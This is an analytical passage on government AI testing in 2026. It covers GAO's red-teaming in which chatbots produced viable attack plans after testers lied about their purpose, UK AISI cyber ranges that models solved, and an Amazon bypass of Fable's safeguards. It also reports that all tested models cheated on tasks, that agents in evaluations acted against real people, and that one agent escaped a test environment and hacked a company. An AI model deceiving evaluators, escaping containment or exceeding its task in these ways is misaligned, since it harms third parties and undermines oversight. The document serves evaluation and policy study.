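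GAO then checked whether the information would work in practice, a step that many red-teaming exercises skip. It consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and checked whether buying the suggested materials would trigger reporting requirements. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in an interview that experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026).

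The investigators' checks also turned up mistakes, including roads in the wrong place in one case and an obstacle that the platform had overlooked in another, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO built nothing, and it acknowledged that safety and time constraints had kept it from verifying every step. Brinsa reports that GAO defined information as viable if someone could probably act on a plan based on it. Such an expert judgment about a document is weaker evidence than watching someone try to carry out the plan. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is a reason for caution, because people with a model's help did no better at real biology work than people with only the internet.

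GAO acknowledges on its summary page that the information "wasn't new" but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. This design can't establish that uplift or how much time the platforms saved, because GAO had no comparison group trying to make the same plans with a search engine.

The report contains no recommendations, so the next step is up to Congress. Hassan asked GAO to describe a problem, and GAO ended by observing that this technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, and one of its first hearings will be on AI risks.

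All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works on safety with each release. OpenAI said it welcomed the chance to respond. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify the findings and disputed the comparison between models. Its objection to the comparison is sound, because two of the platforms faced a different task from the other two. GAO labeled the platforms anonymously, which at least prevents the public from using the results to rank them.

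### Failure counts and failure rates

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and decided that three fell short of its current policies, a failure rate of 0.9%. GAO tested ChatGPT once and got what it wanted, a failure rate of 100%. Both rates are calculated correctly, but OpenAI's is per response and GAO's is per completed attempt.

A small rate per response can produce a large rate per attempt. If each response has an independent chance p of crossing the line, the chance of at least one failure in n responses is

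1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.9%, a user has an even chance of seeing at least one failure after about 75 responses, and a 95% chance after about 325. These figures assume that responses are independent, but in real conversations an attacker learns from each refusal. An attacker could also assemble a plan entirely from answers that each look acceptable on their own. For attacks that take many messages, the rate per attempt is therefore much closer to what officials need to know than the rate per response.

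The rate per response is still useful for other purposes. According to Walsh's account, reported by FedScoop, one company's representatives said that of more than 300 GAO prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got a redirection toward something safer. A developer could compare those shares before and after changing its safeguards, though they are little help in predicting whether a patient attacker will eventually succeed.

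Four successes in four attempts is strong evidence that the problem was common among these products in spring 2026. If all the attempts had the same chance of success, the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 40% to 100%. But GAO tried each platform just once, so a platform where only one in 20 attempts would succeed could have produced the same result by luck.

Volunteer events have a different problem: participants go wherever they can score, which makes raw failure counts misleading. Suppose they send 9,000 messages to product A and report 90 valid failures, and send 1,000 to product B and report 30. A has three times as many reported failures, but B has the higher failure rate, at 3% compared with 1%. If 60 of A's failures came from one trick that participants shared, its developer may have only 31 different problems to fix. An organizer who wants to compare products has to record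 every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, and group duplicate failures.

A fixed protocol solves much of this. Evaluators write down the prompts, the number of attempts and the judging rule beforehand, then apply them to every product. This makes the rates comparable and lets someone else repeat the test next year. But a fixed protocol can miss failures. GAO's prewritten prompts did not work on any of the four platforms. If the investigators had stopped there, they could have reported that all four passed, but a few hours of improvisation reversed every result.

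A better design would standardize the test conditions but let testers choose their own methods. For example, GAO could give each of ten investigators up to 12 hours per platform in each of the two scenarios, without letting them share techniques, and have experts judge the results without knowing which platform produced them. It could then report how many investigators succeeded and how long they took. This would require 80 tests and at most 960 hours of prompting, which seems feasible for an audit that lasted ten months, though checking 80 plans would cost far more than checking four. Even then, nine successes out of ten on one platform and four out of ten on another would be only borderline evidence of a real difference.

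A red-teaming exercise that finds no vulnerabilities is only limited evidence that a system is safe. If a team makes n independent attempts and all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate about ten of 1,000 malicious users might succeed if each tried once. This calculation also assumes that real attackers will behave like the testers, but they may have more time, speak another language, or know a newer technique.

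Two teams attacking the same product separately can provide a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 30 flaws imply a total of about 100. Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and some flaws may be beyond either team. CAMLIS already had two teams, and the organizers of another public event, such as the proposed federal hackathon, could get this estimate at little extra cost.

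### Harms that arise in use

Majumdar and colleagues would say that better counting doesn't help with harms that arise from interactions among a model, its users and the surrounding software, because a team that attacks only the model can't find them. They distinguish model red-teaming from system red-teaming, which they want organizations to carry out at seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. In their view, the purpose of red-teaming is to help developers see what they have done, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in the real world, rather than to collect as many "gotcha" flags as possible.

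Part of this criticism applies to the 2024 events. The online round was a capture-the-flag contest with instructions to produce as many violations as possible. However, the volunteers attacked models in specific roles, such as a meal planner, and the CAMLIS teams attacked office products and looked at the providers' security. A model that answers general cooking questions sensibly might be a dangerous meal planner if the software around it loses the record of a user's nut allergy, and testing the model alone would miss that.

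The contest still left out ordinary users, who aren't trying to trick the meal planner. Someone with a nut allergy may mention it once and trust the menu three weeks later. If a volunteer gets harmful advice on the fortieth attempt to trick the product, the developer learns that such advice is possible, but not how often it reaches people who didn't ask for it or how many of them follow it. Finding that out would require watching ordinary people use the product for several weeks. So Majumdar and colleagues are right about this kind of harm, and recruiting more volunteers to attack the product wouldn't help much.

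GAO's test is more convincing. The investigators bought or signed up for the same products as everyone else, so they faced the filters, account monitoring and suspensions as well as the model. Testers under developer agreements often work with some of these protections switched off, so they learn less about the finished product. Only a test of the whole product could have shown, as GAO's did, that the safeguards on every platform detected something wrong but didn't stop the investigators from getting the information.

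But GAO stopped once it had checked the plans, so it did not test much of the system that might prevent an attack. If the user had been real, the company that suspended the account might have warned the police or done nothing further. A shop assistant might have become suspicious. The errors that GAO found on its site visits might have delayed an attacker or made no difference. Actual cases are the best evidence on these questions, and they are mixed. ABC News notes that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, while Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

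The seven-stage program would be hard for an outside investigator to carry out. GAO tested four companies without their knowledge, so it couldn't question their design decisions or training data. But the secrecy also meant that no company could prepare for the test or decline to take part. Outside investigators who want to see the design process need the developer's cooperation, so they can't test in secret.

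Secrecy also delays fixes. Majumdar and colleagues want organizations to track each finding, fix the important ones, and verify that the fixes work and don't cause new problems. Without that, they say, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise." UK AISI could retest OpenAI's fixes in 2025 because the two were working together. GAO tested the platforms in spring 2026, shared its findings with companies that asked, and published in November. The companies say they have since improved their products, but GAO's report doesn't include a retest. GAO could check with little effort before Hassan's hearing by running the same two scenarios on the current versions, with the same time limit.

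## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

GAO's experts could read a plan for attacking the electrical grid, but nobody could try it out. Hacking is easier to test realistically because evaluators can build a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and let a model attack it. At the start of 2026, no model had finished either of the two ranges that UK AISI used. By December, two models had solved a much harder range in every completed run.

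### How a range is built and scored

Suppose UK AISI wants to test Heron, the imaginary model from the first section. Its engineers create 20 virtual computers, called hosts, and link them into a network with staff accounts, a file server and a research database. They put Heron on another computer at the network's edge and tell it to retrieve a secret that only the database's administrator can open. Heron either produces the secret or doesn't, so a program can score the run without relying on Heron's description of what it did. That matters because all five leading models that UK AISI checked on cyber tasks cheated, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

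The result depends heavily on where Heron starts. If it begins with an employee's password, it skips a stage at which many real attackers fail. UK AISI's first two ranges began after that stage, with the attacker already inside the network. The result also depends on the defenses the engineers include. A range without defenders can show whether Heron finds a route to the goal, but not whether anyone would have caught it.

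Finally, the engineers set the number of attempts and a computing budget, usually in tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI's paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, with no sign of leveling off. If Heron completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15 with 100 million, it would complete about 20 with a billion if the trend held. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

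Evaluators can count either completed steps or completed attacks, and the two can give very different impressions of progress. UK AISI's company range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If each step had the same independent chance s of success, the chance of finishing would be s³². Raising s from 96.3% to 98.4% would then double the chance of finishing, from about 30% to about 60%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and models get stuck at particular ones, but it helps explain why completions can appear suddenly after months of gradual progress.

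As with the chemistry benchmark, a company did much of the construction. The American security company SpecterOps advertises its ranges on a page titled *Cyber Ranges for AI*, which includes UK AISI's thanks for the company's expertise in "designing and building" the first two. *Inspect Cyber* describes a tool that UK AISI has released to standardize how evaluators set up and run such tests.

### The first completions

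Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the ranges. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts.

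Mythos Preview failed at first on the other range, Cooling Tower, which involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range before reaching the industrial part, which the range was mainly meant to test.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three of ten on The Last Ones for the earlier version. That rise could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for the two results overlap widely, from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. But UK AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably between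 versions with the same name. An agency that tests a model before deployment may therefore know little about the version customers later use.

By July, the strongest American models were completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. That month, UK AISI and the Center published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Unlike their joint tests of Claude and o1 in 2024, it covered only hacking, and the model's developer had no agreement with the Center. For comparison, the assessment included American models run without system-level safeguards.

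Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, well ahead of GLM-5.2 but almost certainly behind GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, judging by the other models' scores in the Center's assessment of GLM-5.2. The two institutes called their joint assessment preliminary.

The networks in all these range tests were easy targets. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The institute also predicted that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

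### Zero Energy

UK AISI responded with Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It spent five months on the project and again worked with SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise."

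*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the network's design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own directory of accounts. Its defenses include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software on the machines. The models started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no accounts on it. UK AISI told them only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

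UK AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The model's median run used 73 million tokens, fewer than UK AISI allowed per attempt in April on the far easier network. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

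Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the true success rate, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. The models also worked in a way that UK AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

The most important qualification is that no security team monitored the networks and no human or AI responded to intrusions, although protection software ran automatically. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent team time to notice the attacker and cut it off. UK AISI didn't test whether the models could have stayed hidden.

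The models also started with more access than UK AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. The result is therefore good evidence about the inner defenses but weak evidence about the outer ones. The extra access probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have faced the same network and never succeeded.

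Other conditions also made the attack easier. UK AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well on its virtual machines, and it used software updates from before September 2026. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, so a fully updated network might have been harder to break into. UK AISI also ran the models without their cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get around first.

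But real companies have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as forgotten old systems and employees who click on the wrong link. Most also rely on cloud services, which the range left out. UK AISI expects that better agent software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The results show that these models can break into at least one well-built network, but not how often they would succeed against companies in general.

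OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical," the level above "High" on its scale of cyber risk, and UK AISI said the results supported that rating. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model can qualify either by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy bears almost directly on the second criterion, apart from the setup error, but a simulated company network provides little evidence about the first.

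### After a range is solved

Once a model succeeds on every attempt, the success rate can't measure how much better the next model is. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, so a future model that does the same might be slightly better or vastly better. Time and cost remain informative for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra took about 36% as much time as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 39% as much, which a table of success rates would not have shown.

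The range also makes the difference between generations look more abrupt than it probably was. Its main score allows only success or failure, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero while its successors scored 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a private evaluation with 226 challenges of varying difficulty, made in cooperation with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This large improvement is easier to recognize as one stage in a trend.

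UK AISI's narrower hacking tasks had already proved too easy in the spring to measure Mythos Preview's full ability. The institute used these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI could tell that the model had beaten the trend, but it could not measure by how much because it had no harder tasks.

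Test builders may not be able to keep up with this pace. Zero Energy took five months to build, about as long as the doubling time estimated in February. The obvious next step is a range with active defenders, which UK AISI promised in April and which RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends. But human defenders are expensive and differ in skill, so two models might face very different opposition. An AI defender would be cheaper and easier to reuse, though scores would then depend on which model was defending, and replacing it with a newer one would make results no longer comparable with earlier ones.

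Zero Energy is still useful for testing models below the frontier, even though the best American models always solve it. OpenAI can suspend an account that misuses GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody can take back a downloaded model. If the successors of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 start solving the range, governments will know that this ability is available to anyone with enough computers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab. Outsiders can rerun the tests and check the evidence for each success, which they can't do with UK AISI's private range, but developers can also train on the open ranges.

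### Keeping the agents inside

A good range gives an agent with strong hacking skills a goal, tools and many hours to work, so the agent may also find any gap in the range's outer boundary. Zero Energy's router error was harmless because it only exposed other parts of the simulation. A similar error at the outer boundary could give the agent internet access, and a design review might not catch a wrong setting.

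*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI's account from October 1, describes an incident that summer in which agents "took sustained action against real people" beyond their task during a cyber evaluation. The agents didn't need to escape their environment because UK AISI had given them internet access, as a real attacker would have it. They misused that access in a small number of runs. UK AISI had released a toolkit for evaluating agents safely a year earlier, but an isolated environment offers little protection once evaluators deliberately connect it to the internet.

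The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. With help from the NCSC, it tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs as they happened, and reconsidered how it designs tests and test environments. It then resumed most of its work at the end of September. The November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra came after these changes.

If evaluators cut off the internet, they may underestimate a model that would normally look up documentation or download a tool. They can copy the most useful websites into the range, but then they have to guess which sites the model will use. Monitoring avoids this problem if someone can stop a run quickly enough, which is difficult when dozens of runs go on overnight. Even if only one run in 200 goes wrong, an institute that does 1,000 runs should expect about five incidents.

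UK AISI's experience was common. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords, so the incidents reflect poor security as much as exceptional ability.

The summer's events very likely prompted the incident practices that the Center, the NSA and CISA issued in October, given their timing and subject. The practices start with technical controls, as UK AISI did, because evaluators can't undo an agent's contact with a stranger.

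Another of the practices, notifying the government, is harder to achieve voluntarily. A company that reports an incident risks bad publicity or an investigation, and it may never be found out if it keeps quiet. UK AISI published its own failure and explained what it had changed, which can help other evaluators avoid the same mistake. But it was in a better position to do so than a developer about to launch a product, and one institute's openness isn't evidence that companies will follow.

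### Money, access and influence

UK AISI has far more money than the Center. In mid-2026 the Center had about $15 million for the year, according to Transformer. Congress had appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. UK AISI's budget was almost six times as large, or somewhat under $90 million. It had more than three times the staff but still had nearly twice as much money per employee, which could pay for outside builders and long runs on expensive models.

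Neither UK AISI nor the Center has a legal right to access companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models' release, but warn that its access has been under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. UK AISI still got access to GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards before the model's launch. The Center has five agreements and doesn't seem to lack models to test either.

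Money probably explains most of Britain's better record at finding flaws. A five-month project to build one network is a serious commitment for an office with $15 million. Funding also pays for the time needed to examine a model properly.

What happens to the findings depends much less on money. The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the same day UK AISI published its Zero Energy results. It told organizations to reassess their risks, reduce what they expose to the internet, and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC could act on the result immediately because it had reviewed the range's design and already understood the test.

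UK AISI is also close to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Ministers also use the institute in diplomacy. In October 2026 the British government renewed a partnership with Canada under which the two countries will explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

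The American government has agencies that could fill the NCSC's role. CISA and the NSA already help with the Center's tests, and the NSA is involved in separate, classified cyber benchmarks. But a budget six times larger would not have given the Center more influence on the decision to block Mythos and Fable, or prevented the reported June order to stop publishing. The reported transfer of three senior officials to the White House in October might bring the Center's expertise closer to the decisions, though it could also make the testing look more political.

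British influence also has limits. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the end of UK AISI's tests and two weeks before the results became public. The NCSC can tell companies to update their software, but the British government has shown no sign of being able to delay an American launch. The US government has more power over the companies and has already taken American models off the market, but it has made less use of its testers in exercising that power. Its testers also have less funding and a less attentive audience than Britain's.

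More money would therefore help the Center most with the work that UK AISI does before publication, such as building ranges and searching for flaws. Publication and follow-up cost less. The White House could let the Center publish its findings on American models without spending anything, and CISA could issue advice the same day.

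## Classified cyber testing under Executive Order 14409

UK AISI kept the details of Zero Energy private but published the scores, the costs and its own setup error. The American government has been much more secretive about its newest hacking tests. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told national security officials to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary system for testing the strongest models before release. Within a month, before the benchmark or the testing system was ready, the government had forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

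### Who decides what under Section 3

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the Director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until August 1, and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Secretary acting through the Director of NIST. The order does not mention the Center, which had been testing models' hacking ability since 2024.

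Section 3(a) requires these officials to build and maintain "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." For example, if the benchmark had 100 hacking tasks, the threshold might be solving 50 of them. The order contains no number or public definition.

The order is less clear about who makes the final decision. After assigning the threshold to the three departments, it gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. The previous sentence of the order calls for determining only the threshold, so read literally, the director sets the threshold and the order doesn't specify who designates a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the director to have both powers. In a letter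 reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd takes the sentence to mean that the director decides when to share assessments with developers, which is hard to reconcile with the wording. The difference between the first two readings probably matters little in practice, because an official who sets a secret threshold and helps build the secret test will have the main say in which models cross it.

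Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and use. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, so that companies running critical infrastructure can look for flaws in their own systems. A separate clearinghouse led by the Treasury, which Protect Democracy (2026) calls "GOLD EAGLE" in a court motion, is meant to coordinate the repairs.

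Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This stops officials from citing Section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but it doesn't stop them from requiring one under another law, and Section 5 preserves every department's existing legal powers. Section 5 also rules out using the order to sue the government, so a developer that felt coerced could not go to court over a breach of Section 3.

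### Thirty days before what

Accounts of the order differ on when the 30 days end. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a month of "pre-publication access," and Fortune (2026) places the access before "broader release." The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both place the period before other partners get the model.

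The law firm and the research service are right. The text refers to a period of up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners." The word "other" suggests the government is the first trusted partner.

Suppose Heron's developer plans to give the model to 20 banks and hospitals on October 1 and to the public on November 1. Government access can begin on September 1, 61 days before the public launch, so the testers can look for dangers before anyone else outside the company has Heron. If the 30 days ran before the public release instead, government access would begin on October 2, after the banks and hospitals had the model.

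The period is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the terms. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order doesn't say when the period ends for a developer that skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public.

### The Center stops publishing

On June 9, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to stop publishing. Budd's letter cites the article, Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow." According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Center was to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect, but it could keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal's sources said some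 people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the Center already did.

Budd, a Republican, didn't object to giving the NSA a role, but he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the Center publish "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark makers, and that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

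The pause either never covered Chinese models or ended quickly for them, since the Center published assessments of three in July and August. There is no sign that officials eased it for American models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reported that the Center had no permanent leader and "has stopped publishing its research." That claim is too broad, given the reports on Chinese models and the October guidance on incidents, but it is consistent with the record on American models. The pause seems to have continued after its stated reason ended in August, when the White House declared the new framework finished, unless putting the order into effect includes running the tests indefinitely.

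The same Associated Press story, carried as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), reported that Center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under the October plan, three of them would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, one of whom had helped impose the pause.

### How the government took Mythos and Fable off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work.

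Three days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The law firm called the use of export controls on AI models "unprecedented." Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government didn't publish the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

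The trigger was a report from Amazon, not a government test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

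Anthropic then checked whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, attackers could already get the same help from several other available models. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, though, and it compared the models only on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The bypass might also get Fable to find harder flaws that other models would miss. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but outsiders can't check this without seeing how it works.

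The Center seems to have tested the model shortly before the ban, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Politico's list of officials who took part in the White House's first discussions, as relayed by Transformer, included nobody from the Center or the NSA. It did include Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, a senior export control official and several presidential aides. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

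Testing may have mattered more in getting the ban lifted. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the Center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If the Center thought so of the old ones, its findings can't have been a good reason for the ban. However, the only public account of those findings comes from Anthropic, the company being tested. This is a real drawback of the publication pause, because a report from the Center could have supported either the government's decision or Anthropic's complaint about it.

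On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counted 18 days from start to finish. Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, since they could vet a list of organizations but not the general public.

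The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign engineers to help the testers, supply computing power, and share its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic may have wanted to do the rest anyway. But it announced these commitments on the day the government let it sell its best model again.

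### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices had asked OpenAI to initially release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

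The limited preview started on June 26. About 20 partners had access at first, according to Quartz (2026). The Center then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on July 9, after a 13-day delay, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The tests took place before the wider release, but nobody has published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have changed the date. Transformer judges that the Center was only peripherally involved in the decisions.

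Axios' source described the outcome as a green light from the government. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies."

Legally, the official seems to be right. There is no public sign that OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's, and it described its cooperation as voluntary. OpenAI had also started working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a ban can't fully explain its cooperation.

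But Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24, 12 days after signing the letter to Anthropic. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware say Lutnick warned him not to release GPT-5.6 to the public without approval from government agencies. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model." OpenAI could legally have refused, but that would have been a large risk when Lutnick had just shut down a competitor's product, so the delay of GPT-5.6 was at least partly coerced.

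Neither case tests the framework, which officials didn't finish until August. A company that agrees to 30 days of testing under clear rules might face less improvised pressure than OpenAI did. But the framework can't take away the Commerce Department's power to send another letter, and every developer considering staying out of the testing now knows the department has used that power.

A finished benchmark also wouldn't have settled the dispute about Fable. The order calls for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, but the Amazon report was about safeguards. Fable and Mythos would get the same score with their safeguards removed, even though one was far safer to sell to the public than the other. To decide about Fable, officials needed to know how hard it was to get past its safeguards and what an attacker would gain by doing so.

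Anthropic has proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first measure. The companies developing the scale have an interest in low scores, so the government would need its own testers to apply it. But having to score each measure would at least make officials explain why they were banning one model and not another that could do the same thing.

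### The finished framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

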